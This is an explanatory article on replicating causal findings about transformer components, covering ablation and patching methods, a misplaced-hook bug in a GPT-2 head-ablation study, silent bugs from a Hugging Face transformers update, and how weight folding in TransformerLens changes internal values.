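# Replicating causal findings about neural network components across independent implementations

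## What is a causal finding about a model component, and what counts as a second implementation?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Much of it relies on removing part of a network and seeing what gets worse. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, did this to Llama-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads (units that carry information from one word to another). They disabled one head at a time and tested the model on the same 1,600 two-digit arithmetic questions each time. For 976 of the heads, accuracy fell by two percentage points or less. Disabling head 22 of layer 17 lowered accuracy from 74.8% to 53.4% overall, and from 96.8% to 42.9% on addition.

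The simplest causal finding about a component has the form "removing head H lowers the model's score on task T", and newer work still reports findings like this. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, report that zeroing two heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowers its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, by 35 points. They call such heads necessary but not sufficient, because the model did badly when they kept the task-specific heads and knocked out most of the others.

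Both findings are claims about a trained network, but a program produced each number by loading the network, running it, disabling the head and scoring the answers. A faulty program can produce a large, consistent effect that is entirely false. Telling how much of a result comes from the network and how much from the program requires a second program, and deciding what counts as "second" requires knowing what the first one consists of.

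### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all this work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them, so at any depth a token's vector is the original plus everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.

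A layer adds to the stream twice, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out:

- vector after attention = vector before + sum of the outputs of the attention heads
- vector after the layer = vector after attention + output of the MLP layer

An attention head takes a weighted sum of the vectors at the current and earlier positions, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves, and multiplies it by matrices learned in training. Only attention heads move information between positions. The MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons,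 and Llama-7B has 11,008 of them per layer. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

Because the residual stream is a sum, each head and MLP layer makes a separate direct contribution to the logits. Removing a component takes away that contribution and also changes the input to every later layer. Later layers can partly compensate for the removal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then replace part of its contribution; they cite a figure of about 0.7 of the original. The drop after a removal therefore measures the effect of the removal, and may understate what the component does in the intact model.

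The same computation also has more than one correct form. The original transformer paper stacks the results of all the heads in a layer end to end and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and show that the result equals the sum of the separate head outputs. Programmers usually prefer the stacked version because it runs faster. In that version, a single head's contribution to the stream never exists separately in memory, so anyone who wants to remove it has to find an equivalent step.

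Heads, neurons and layers are divisions of the architecture, and each may have more than one function. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites the model's internal values as a sparse combination of learned features, and intervene on those features instead. Here, "component" means any named part that researchers can deliberately change, including heads, neurons, layers and SAE features.

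### Ways of intervening

An ablation replaces a component's contribution with something the experimenter chooses. Zero ablation uses zeros, which is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value. If a head adds roughly the same vector on every prompt, the later layers learned to work with that vector present, and zeroing it can put the model in a state that never occurred in training. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that this deletes the information that varies across the set and preserves whatever is constant, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment removes.

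Resample ablation replaces a component's value with its value from another prompt and averages the effects over many such draws. As *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes, this differs from averaging the values themselves, which is what mean ablation does. Suppose a neuron takes the value 4 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, and a later layer responds only to values above 3. Mean ablation inserts 2 every time, so the later layer never responds. Resample ablation inserts 4 about half the time, so the later layer responds on about half the runs.

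None of the three is right for every purpose. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, deliberately uses zero ablation, partly because mean ablation barely separated groups of heads in its pilot runs. It treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are switched off completely.

Activation patching replaces a value in one run of a model with the corresponding value from a run on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which differ only in the landmark. If patching a component shifts the answer from Rome towards Paris, that component deals with the landmark. Copying Louvre values into the Colosseum run tests whether a component is necessary for "Rome" (they call this noising, and it is the same as resample ablation). Copying Colosseum values into the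 Louvre run tests whether the component is enough to bring "Rome" back (denoising). These tests can give different results. If the answer needs two components together, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. Two researchers who both write "we patched head H" may therefore have run opposite tests.

Steering adds a chosen direction v to the network's internal values h, without removing anything. At a chosen strength α, h becomes h + αv. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that if steering reliably shifts behaviour, this proves that v can be used to control the network, but not that the network uses v in its own computation.

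Weight editing changes a model's stored parameters rather than directly changing the values it computes as it runs. Yu and Ananiadou removed heads this way, setting all of a head's parameters to zero. If a head has its own weights, this has the same effect as zeroing its output. But in the models that Bair and colleagues studied, several heads share one set of key and value weights (two of the matrices inside attention), so zeroing all the weights head H uses also disables the other heads that share them. A full description of an experiment therefore has to say more than "we removed head H".

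### Measuring the effect

The effect size is the average change in a chosen output measure. A common choice is the log-probability of the correct answer, which Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, uses in this form:

effect size = average over prompts of [ log p(correct) before − log p(correct) after ]

A positive number means that the intervention hurt. If the answer is several tokens long, the log-probabilities of its tokens are summed first. With three prompts and invented figures, using natural logarithms:

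| Prompt and correct answer | p before | p after | log p before − log p after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum is in: Rome | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.693 |
| The Louvre is in: Paris | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.105 |
| The Parthenon is in: Athens | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.223 |

The three differences add up to 0.575, and the effect size is a third of that, about 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Most of it comes from a single prompt, and on the third prompt the removal helped. The result also depends on the measure. In plain probability, the 0.05 drop on the second prompt and the 0.05 rise on the third cancel exactly. In log-probability, the rise is twice as large as the drop. Accuracy would not change unless another token became more probable than the right one.

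Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They tend to prefer measures that are continuous and roughly linear in the logits. They also advise computing several measures, since each takes little compute compared with running the model.

A finding thus has more parts than the sentence "head H matters for T" states. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the measure and the reference distribution among the choices that papers often leave implicit. Joshi and colleagues borrow two terms from statistics: the estimand, which is the exact quantity that would answer the question, and the estimator, which is the procedure that approximates it. For an ablation, the model, component, replacement value, measure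 and kind of prompt define the estimand. Switching from zero to mean ablation changes the estimand, so a different number does not contradict the original finding. Writing the same zero ablation in another library changes only the estimator, so a different number points to a problem in at least one of the implementations.

The estimand also limits the conclusions one can draw. An intervention supports a claim about how a particular edit changes a particular measure, averaged over a particular set of prompts. It does not establish that the component is *the* mechanism, or that no other route through the network could produce the same effect. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues labelled 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as going beyond what the method had shown. They attributed this to loose vocabulary rather than unreliable results.

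### The five layers of an implementation

An implementation is everything that turns a described experiment into a number. It has five layers.

The weights file holds the trained parameters. The model code is the program that applies them to tokens, usually a shared library. Arithmetic and hardware include the number format, the order of the additions and the processor. The intervention code makes the change, typically through a hook, which is a function attached to a point in the model's code that reads or alters the values passing through. The measurement code holds the prompts, defines which token counts as correct, and averages the results.

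The same intervention can be coded in several ways. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) set three neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to the value 10, which makes the model complete "The truth is the" with a word like "lie". They write this edit once as an ordinary hook in PyTorch, the standard software library for neural networks, and once in their own tool, NNsight, and the two listings look quite different.

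The table shows which layers stay fixed in each kind of repeat. Its examples come from Huang's study of GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied language model.

| Layer | Example | Re-run | Second implementation | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights file | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | Same | Same trained model, perhaps from another file | New if the model is new |
| Model code | Hugging Face transformers 4.57.3 | Same | Same or independent | Same or new |
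| Arithmetic and hardware | PyTorch 2.8.0 on an Apple M5 processor | Same, or another machine | Same or independent | Same or new |
| Intervention code | Hook on the input of the output matrix | Same | Same or independent | Same or new |
| Measurement code | Log-probability on a word-copying task | Same | Same or independent | New if the task is new |

A re-run executes the original code again. A second implementation tests the same claim on the same trained model, with at least one layer that somebody else wrote or supplied. A quantised file, which stores the weights with fewer bits, strictly defines a slightly different function, so the weights row needs some care. An extension takes the claim to another model or task, and its failure does not show that the original result was wrong. Bair and colleagues' finding about two heads in Llama 3.1 8B extends the idea that a few heads carry arithmetic,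 but it does not test the result for head 22 of layer 17 in Llama-7B, which is a different network.

The same paper has a borderline case. Its two heads also appear in earlier work by Nikankin and colleagues on the same model, which found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. This separate line of work supports the claim that the two heads matter to arithmetic, but it doesn't count as a second implementation for the 35-point drop because the two studies didn't measure the same quantity.

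Standard definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" conflict. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), calls a result "reproduced" when another team obtains it with the original team's materials, and "replicated" when another team obtains it with materials "which they develop completely independently". Until May 2020, ACM used the words the other way round. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and replicability as consistent results from studies that each gathered their own data. If a team rebuilds an ablation from scratch and runs it on the same model and prompts, ACM would call a matching result replicated. Under the National Academies' definitions, it arguably fits neither word, because the code is new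 and the data are old. The terms "re-run", "second implementation" and "extension" avoid this confusion. A second implementation needs only one independent layer, which is less than ACM requires for a replicated result.

### Why one implementation is not enough

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe the pattern common to research on network internals: experimenters insert their code between the network's computational steps, interleaved with the code that runs it. The published number is therefore a joint product:

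reported effect = F(weights, model code, arithmetic, intervention code, measurement code)

The claim is about the trained network, but the observation is a single value of F, from which we cannot tell how much each input contributed. Running the same program again does not help, because every input that might have caused an error stays the same, so any such error would recur.

Huang's study contains all three kinds of repeat. Re-runs of its three experiments matched the saved result files byte for byte, apart from the time stamp. Changing only the intervention code, with the model, inputs and nominal head numbers held fixed, replaced all five of the heads that had looked most important, because the older hook did not isolate single heads. Only this change exposed the fault, and a re-run with the older hook would presumably also have matched byte for byte. In an extension to DistilGPT2, a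 smaller relative of GPT-2 small, removing certain heads again did more damage than removing randomly chosen ones, though the model's starting accuracy on the copying task was 90.0%, compared with 99.5% for GPT-2 small.

The test relies on a proof by Elhage and colleagues that stacked heads and separately summed heads are the same function. The effect of removing one head therefore cannot depend on which version a programmer wrote, beyond small rounding differences. If the effect differs by more than that, it is a property of the program.

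## Can two programs that claim to remove the same attention head give different answers?

They can, for two reasons. One program may have a bug that makes it edit something other than the head. Or both programs may work as intended but implement different definitions of "remove". It matters which has happened, because a bug needs to be fixed, while a difference in definition only needs to be stated.

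### Before or after the output matrix

In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's twelve heads supplies 64 numbers to a shared output matrix, which transforms these 768 numbers into another 768. A programmer trying to remove the first head might zero the first 64 numbers either before or after this multiplication, and the two versions of the code look much alike. Only zeroing them before the multiplication removes the head, because each number that comes out combines contributions from all twelve heads.

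A layer with two heads is enough to show this. Let head A output the number a = 2 and head B the number b = 1, and let a 2×2 matrix turn this pair into two output channels:

- channel 1 = 1·a + 2·b = 2 + 2 = 4
- channel 2 = 3·a + 1·b = 6 + 1 = 7

Head A contributes (2, 6) and head B contributes (2, 1), which add up to (4, 7). Setting a to zero before the matrix leaves only head B's contribution, (2, 1). Zeroing channel 1 after the matrix, on the assumption that the first channel belongs to the first head, leaves (0, 7). That edit removes 2 units from each head's contribution and leaves 6 of the 8 units that head A wrote.

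The error can even reverse a ranking. Suppose the later layers use only channel 2 for the task in question:

| Edit | Output of the layer | Change in channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 7) | 0 |
| Head A zeroed before the matrix | (2, 1) | −6 |
| "Head A" zeroed after the matrix | (0, 7) | 0 |
| Head B zeroed before the matrix | (2, 6) | −1 |
| "Head B" zeroed after the matrix | (4, 0) | −7 |

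The correct edits show that head A matters six times as much as head B, but the faulty edits make head A look useless and head B essential. The two placements are guaranteed to agree only if every off-diagonal entry of the matrix is zero, so that each head writes only to its own channels. There is no reason to expect training to produce such a matrix.

Huang found the faulty version in an existing, unaudited head-ablation program. The mistake is easy to make because PyTorch lets a programmer attach a hook to a whole attention module, and that hook receives the module's output after multiplication by the output matrix. The correct hook goes one level deeper, on the input to the output matrix. Huang does not name the program, so the case shows that people make this mistake in practice but not how often.

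### Huang's comparison on GPT-2 small

To see how much the placement matters in a trained model, Huang ran both hooks on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small (12 layers of 12 heads). In the copying task, the model reads four random common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should produce the fourth. Huang generated 200 of these sequences and, before measuring any head, split them into a discovery half for choosing heads and a held-out half for testing the choice. Without the split, the five largest of the 144 noisy measurements would be too high, because some would rank in the top five by luck.

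The two hooks gave nearly unrelated results. Across the 144 heads, the correlation between their measured effects was 0.057, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. For a typical head, the two results differed by 0.067 nats. Huang calls this difference comparable to the effect of the most important heads, but it is only about a sixth of that effect. It is still more than twice the average effect of a randomly drawn head, so for most heads the error would be larger than the effect being measured.

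With the correct hook, the heads selected on the discovery half were heads 0, 7 and 10 of layer 0, head 3 of layer 1 and head 0 of layer 11. Their average effect on the held-out half was 0.412 nats (95% confidence interval 0.353 to 0.474), which means that removing one of these heads typically multiplied the probability of the right word by about 0.66. The ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly the same in the two halves (rank correlation 0.974), which rules out luck in the choice of prompts. Comparing the halves could not have exposed the faulty hook, because it zeroes the same wrong slice in both.

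Removing any head might do some damage, so Huang compared the five with matched controls by applying the same intervention to other heads. A thousand random draws of five heads had an average effect of 0.029 nats, and 90% of them fell between −0.033 and 0.113. A thousand more draws, taken from the same layers as the chosen five, averaged 0.051. No draw of either kind reached the chosen heads' 0.412. The p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of draws and k is the number with an effect at least as large as that of the chosen heads. Here it is 1/1,001, or about 0.001, the smallest value a thousand draws can produce.

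It is much less clear whether these heads matter to copying in particular. Huang's comparison task was adding two numbers between 1 and 20. GPT-2 small's accuracy on it was already 0.0%, so damage could show up only in log-probability. Removing the five heads hurt copying more than addition by 0.139 nats, against 0.011 for random heads, but about 77 of the 1,000 random draws produced a gap at least as large (p = 0.078). Huang then committed in advance to a single larger run with 500 examples per task. The gap shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274, though removing the five heads still hurt copying more than removing random heads did. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where their output feeds every later layer, so it is quite possible that removing them harms the model in general. Huang claims only that the intervention has an effect, not that the heads carry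 out copying.

The same pipeline gave similar results on DistilGPT2, which has 72 heads. The two hooks' results were again uncorrelated (a correlation of 0.001), and their top five heads again had none in common. Removing the heads chosen with the correct hook had an effect of 0.586 nats, against 0.080 for random heads. On this model the damage did concentrate on copying, with a gap of 0.492 nats between the tasks and a p-value of 0.001. This does not strengthen the weaker specificity result for GPT-2 small, but it confirms that the fault in the hook does not depend on one particular set of weights, as the algebra implies.

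Both hooks ran without errors and produced believable numbers. A no-op control, which writes a value back unchanged, would also have missed the fault, because copying a module's output onto itself has no effect wherever the hook is placed. Before the experiment starts, Huang's code tests the placement directly on a small GPT-2. It checks that the correct hook zeroes the requested slice of the output matrix's input and leaves the other channels unchanged. It also checks that the faulty hook changes the logits without changing that input, whereas actually removing a head would have to change the input.

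### A library update that changed what the same code selected

Huang's hook was wrong from the start. Code can also become wrong without anyone editing it, when a library it depends on changes.

Most researchers load open models through Hugging Face's transformers library. A Llama layer in that library used to return a tuple, a Python container for several objects. The first object held the vectors that the layer passes on, so code retrieved them with `output[0]`. Older NNsight documentation shows the same method for a GPT-2 layer. Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that Llama and Qwen layers began returning the vectors directly in version 4.54, as a tensor (an array of numbers with several axes), and that this change caused "silent bugs in many interpretability experiments".

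The bugs were silent because `[0]` is valid Python for both kinds of object and means something different for each. On the tuple, it picked out the whole array of vectors. That array has three axes, which the current documentation of nnsight gives as batch, sequence and hidden: the prompt, the token's position in it, and the channel. On a bare tensor, `[0]` takes the first entry along the first axis, which is the first prompt in the batch. The rules of indexing then settle what each line of older code does:

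| Code | With a tuple | With a tensor |
|---|---|---|
| `output[0][:] = 0` | Zeroes the layer's output for every prompt | Zeroes it for the first prompt only |
| `output[0][:, -1] = 0` | Zeroes the last token's vector in every prompt | Zeroes the last channel at every token of the first prompt |
| `output[0][:, -1, :] = 0` | Zeroes the last token's vector in every prompt | Stops with an error, because only two axes are left |

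In a batch of eight prompts, the first line now edits only one, so the average effect is roughly an eighth of its true size and an important layer looks unimportant. The line still works correctly on a batch of one, so a researcher who tested the code on a single prompt before scaling up would have seen the expected change and had no warning. The second line is worse because it edits a different quantity. A researcher who had written out all three axes was better off, because the program crashed and revealed the problem.

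A careful reader of the release notes could have missed the change. The copy in *pypi transformers 4.54.0* lists six breaking changes, none of which concerns what a layer returns. The notes also describe a refactor that moved the handling of optional outputs, such as attention weights, out of the models' main code. That refactor probably caused the change, but the notes don't mention a connection.

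The reverse mismatch caused a crash. An example program from the chip maker NVIDIA swaps Llama's layers for NVIDIA's own, which still returned a tuple after the library had begun to expect a tensor. The library called a tensor function on the tuple, and Python stopped with the message that a tuple "has no attribute 'contiguous'". *fix(examples): te_llama compatibility with transformers >= 4.57* (sbhavani, 2026) fixed this by returning the tensor directly. The same library change therefore crashed one kind of program and altered another without an error, because a tuple lacks a tensor's functions but a tensor accepts an index meant for a tuple. The fix dates the change to version 4.57, close to the release that sbhavani tested. Dumas's date is better, because tests that run whenever the nnterp library loads a model caught the change on the day 4.54 came out.

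According to the current nnsight documentation, a GPT-2 layer returns a plain tensor but its attention module still returns a tuple, so `output[0]` is wrong for the layer but still correct for the attention module. Dumas does not list the affected experiments, and it is unknown how many published numbers changed, if any. If a paper supplies its code without the library versions, someone who runs it with the current versions may be running a different experiment.

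### Zero ablation and mean ablation ask different questions

Now suppose that two programs both place the hook correctly and both use the same library version. They can still disagree if one replaces the head's output with zeros and the other with its average. *Thinking Sparks!* explains why by splitting a head's output on a prompt x into two parts:

h(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the head's average output over a reference set of prompts, and δ(x) is the difference between its output on prompt x and that average. Mean ablation removes only δ(x), while zero ablation removes both terms, so the two edits differ by exactly μ. When μ is close to zero, they are practically the same experiment, and the larger μ is, the more their results can differ.

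The disagreement should therefore vary from model to model, and it does. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tested grammar in several language models. For each grammatical rule, the study used 500 pairs of sentences to pick the 1% of units (single numbers inside the network) most closely tied to it. It then ablated those units with zero ablation and with mean ablation, and scored the model on 500 other pairs. The drops in score under the two methods correlated at between 0.988 and 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The models with near-perfect correlations had average activations of around 0.0001 or less, while many of GPT-2's averages were clearly different from zero.

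That explanation is convincing, but the correlations make the agreement look more impressive than it is. Mean-ablating the chosen units lowered performance by 7.88% on average, compared with 5.82% for random units. Much of the drop therefore came from disturbing the network at all, so two methods can produce similar drops even if they give different results about what the chosen units do.

Bair and colleagues report a clearer case of agreement. Removing the five heads in Llama 3.1 8B that matter most for GSM8K lowered the score by 40.6 points under zero ablation and 36.3 under mean ablation, with standard deviations of about 6 points. Removing five random heads lowered it by only 6.0 points. The replacement value makes little difference for these heads. This is consistent with the near-zero averages that the grammar study found in Llama, although that study measured single units, not heads.

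*Beyond Importance* (2026) ranked 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small by their importance for recalling facts. The first-layer MLP came first under zero ablation, mean ablation and replacement with values from a matched prompt, though the size of the effect depended on the method. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) points out that this MLP strongly influences GPT-2's output whatever the task. Agreement on the top group is therefore an easy test to pass, since any reasonable method should rank that MLP at or near the top.

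The most striking disagreement comes from a hobbyist who worked on a single layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, with a consumer graphics card. The hobbyist trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of layer 12 and found a feature that responds when a word or phrase occurs for the second time. To find out which head drives it, the hobbyist ablated the layer's heads one at a time, over 2,000 test sequences:

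| Head in layer 12 | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0 | +14% |

Under zero ablation, head 3 looks like the source of the feature, and the hobbyist had half-written a report saying so. Under mean ablation, removing any single head doesn't lower the feature at all. The split into μ and δ(x) suggests how both results can be true. Head 3 may add a roughly constant push that helps the feature fire but carries no information about whether this particular word is a repeat. The feature would then need head 3, even though head 3 doesn't detect repetition. Saying that the head drives the feature sounds like a claim about detection, so mean ablation is the better test of it. But mean ablation could also show no effect for other reasons, such as many heads each contributing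 a little, or backup heads compensating for the one removed.

This result covers one layer of one model, and the effect sizes come from one run. It also doesn't always hold within that layer. When the hobbyist ablated head 6, a different feature, which responds to parallel phrasing, fell by about 30% under both methods.

### Patching and circuit scores depend on the method too

The replacement value is only one of the choices experimenters make. Two studies, from 2023 and 2024, examined many of the others, and both focused on GPT-2 models.

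Zhang and Nanda studied denoising, the form of activation patching that tries to restore the right answer in a run on a corrupted prompt. There are two popular ways to corrupt a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". One adds strong random noise to the vectors for "The Eiffel Tower". The other swaps in a matched phrase, "The Colosseum", which leaves an ordinary sentence with a different answer.

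They compared noise with matched phrases on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, restoring MLP layers five at a time. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 under noise, but the peak was hardly noticeable with matched phrases. That peak had been evidence for a well-known claim by Meng and colleagues (2022) that GPT models recall facts mainly in their early and middle MLP layers. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher under noise than with matched phrases.

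Zhang and Nanda then turned to indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should answer "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier traced this ability in GPT-2 small to a particular set of attention heads. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, and they detected different heads with the two kinds of corruption. All of these heads belonged to the published set, so the methods disagreed about which of the known heads had unusually large effects. Adding noise also made head 10 of layer 0 appear harmful to the task, although earlier evidence shows that this head helps by signalling that a name has appeared before. The head reads the noised vectors directly, and its normal attention pattern largely disappeared when they added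 noise.

Zhang and Nanda concluded that noise can push a model into states that disrupt its normal workings, and recommended using matched prompts instead. They did not call the older results false. In some arithmetic tasks with another model, GPT-J, matched prompts gave sharper peaks than noise did.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, examined a different kind of claim. A circuit is a set of components that supposedly does a task by itself. To test one, researchers ablate everything outside it and ask how much of the model's behaviour survives. For IOI, the usual score compares the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names:

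faithfulness = 100 × (gap with only the circuit intact) / (gap in the full model)

Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% for their IOI circuit. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with different ablation methods. Ablating the individual connections outside the circuit, instead of whole components, raised the median score to well over 100%. Ablating with values from other prompts instead of average values lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the ablated model assigned a higher probability to the wrong name than to the right one.

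The order of averaging also mattered. Suppose the full model's gap is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit alone gives 3 and 1. Averaging the gaps first gives (3 + 1)/(4 + 0.5), or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Both calculations are correct, and a paper could call either one "average faithfulness". Even with the method fixed, the scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. The average could therefore look good even if the circuit did not behave like the model on many prompts.

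A small experiment in the same paper shows that ablation methods can disagree without any of them being flawed. It used a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a known program, so they knew exactly how it worked. The program outputs the share of the characters so far that are the letter x. One connection in the network carries only information about each token's position, which is the same for every input. This connection counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not when its values are replaced with those from another prompt, which contain the same information. Other researchers had compared the results of three automatic search methods on this network with the zero-ablation circuit, and the methods had seemed to fail. But all three methods work by swapping in values from other prompts, and their results were perfect when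 compared with the correct circuit for that kind of ablation.

Later papers have begun to check their results with a second ablation method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments and then repeats them with averages. Bair and colleagues, the grammar study and *Beyond Importance* also report a second method. But the field has not settled on a standard, and these checks mostly compare zeros with averages. They don't test the choice of token positions, whether to ablate connections or whole components, or the order of averaging, all of which greatly changed the IOI scores.

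The problem may also be less severe in newer models than the older studies suggest. GPT-2 had the weakest agreement between zero and mean ablation in the grammar study, and much of the evidence for sensitivity to method comes from GPT-2. But this can explain only part of the sensitivity, because the IOI scores also changed when Miller and colleagues switched between averages and values from other prompts, neither of which involves zeros.

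### Telling a bug from an underspecified method

Whether a program has a bug depends on what someone claims its output shows. Huang's hook correctly zeroes 64 channels of an attention module's output, and a paper about those channels could have used it. It became a bug when somebody reported the result as the effect of removing a head.

A researcher can tell a bug from a difference in definition by giving both programs the same definition. If one program replaced the head's output with zeros and the other used averages, the researcher can rerun the first with the second's averages. If the results now match, the programs were measuring different things and both may be sound. If they still differ, either one program has a bug or the definition is still incomplete. Miller and colleagues list what a complete definition specifies: how finely to divide the network, whether to cut components or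 connections, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to destroy or restore the signal, and whether to edit the circuit or everything outside it. They compared seven earlier studies by this list and found that no two had made all the same choices. The definition must also specify the output measure and the order of averaging.

A bug and a difference in what "remove" means can also occur together. The hobbyist's report on Gemma includes a short hook that attaches to the whole attention module, as Huang's faulty hook did, and then tries to select a head there. The output there normally has no separate axis for heads, so the printed code would stop with an error, and the figures presumably came from different code. Until someone checks where that other code acted, the change from −57% to +7% could be due to the difference between zeros and averages, a misplaced hook, or both.

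## Can the code that runs the model change the finding?

Two programs can define head removal the same way, place the hook correctly and still produce different results, because they run the model itself with different code. The same weights can run in Hugging Face's transformers library, in an interpretability library with its own version of the architecture, or with a fused kernel, a GPU program that merges several steps to save time. Researchers usually choose this code by choosing a library, but sometimes it depends only on which optional packages are installed.

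### Rewriting the model or wrapping it

TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, originally reimplemented the models it supported in its own code. Its *Getting Started* describes a single transformer implementation that covers many slightly different GPT-style models. Intervention code written for one model works on another once the researcher changes the model's name, but somebody had to fit each new architecture into the shared code by hand. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026), the library's main maintainer, calls any divergence from the Hugging Face version "a latent source of bugs".

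Wrapping libraries, such as NNsight, keep the original code and attach hooks to it. Hugging Face keeps GPT-2's layers under `model.transformer.h` and Llama's under `model.model.layers`, so nnterp adds uniform names on top of NNsight. A wrapper preserves the original model's behaviour exactly, but it passes on every change to the underlying library, such as the new return type in transformers 4.54. When nnterp loads a model, it checks that the arrays have the expected shapes, that attention weights sum to 1 and that interventions change the output. Dumas describes these as sanity checks, not guarantees of correctness.

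TransformerLens switched to wrapping in version 3, released in April 2026. Larson reports that the new loader supports 48 architectures, compared with about two dozen model families at the time of version 2. Each architecture now needs an adapter that maps Hugging Face's parts onto TransformerLens's names. A test suite compares each adapter's output with the original model's.

A wrapper can change which code runs. For example, nnterp has to switch the model to a slower attention routine to expose attention probabilities, because faster ones such as Flash Attention don't make them available. An adapter can also use the same hook name for different quantities in different models. In most models, TransformerLens's hooks for the input to attention read the residual stream before normalisation. In OLMo 2, which normalises at a different point, they read the stream after attention, according to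 TransformerLens's *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*.

A rewritten model may differ from the original, but comparing their outputs can reveal the difference. The same comparison can't detect an error that a wrapped model inherits from the original, because both produce the same outputs.

### The same predictions from different internal values

The older TransformerLens loader also altered the weights by default. This leaves the model's predictions unchanged, apart from rounding, but changes many of the internal values that researchers read and edit.

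The main one involves LayerNorm, a step that rescales a vector before it enters an attention or MLP layer. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, then multiplies each channel by a learned scale g and adds a learned bias b. If n is the vector after the subtraction and division, and W is the next matrix, then

W(g·n + b) = (Wg)·n + Wb

so a program can multiply the scale into the matrix in advance and add Wb as a constant. This is called folding. With one channel and n = 1.5, g = 2, b = 1 and W = 3, the original LayerNorm outputs 4 and the matrix turns that into 12. After folding, LayerNorm outputs 1.5, the new matrix is 6 and the constant is 3, which again gives 12. Anyone who reads the LayerNorm output will find 4 in one program and 1.5 in the other.

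Centring removes the mean from whatever a component writes to the residual stream. A head that wrote (5, 1, 3) now writes (2, −2, 0). In models like GPT-2 the next LayerNorm would have subtracted the mean anyway, so nothing downstream changes, but the length of the head's contribution falls from 5.9 to 2.8. The loader's options change different values:

| Change to the weights | What differs from Hugging Face | What stays the same |
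|---|---|---|
| Folding LayerNorm's scale and bias | The LayerNorm output | The output of the next matrix |
| Centring what components write | Head and MLP outputs, and the residual stream | Every LayerNorm output |
| Centring the unembedding matrix | The logits | Differences between logits, and probabilities |
| Folding value biases | Each head's output | The attention layer's total output |

Two correct programs can give different zero-ablation effects for the same head of the same trained model, by an amount that depends on the size of the head's value bias. In GPT-2, an attention head averages vectors that all include this bias, which is a learned constant. Since the attention weights sum to 1, the constant passes through the average unchanged, and a program can fold it into a bias that belongs to the whole layer. Suppose a head's output on some prompt is 2.5, of which 2 is this constant.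 Zeroing the head removes 2.5 in the original model but only 0.5 in the folded one, because the other 2 is now in the layer's bias. Mean ablation gives the same result in both, since it removes only the part that varies between prompts.

An SAE trained on one version's residual stream will receive inputs unlike those it was trained on when applied to the other version. Raw logits will also differ between versions. Reporting log-probabilities, as Huang's study does, avoids this problem.

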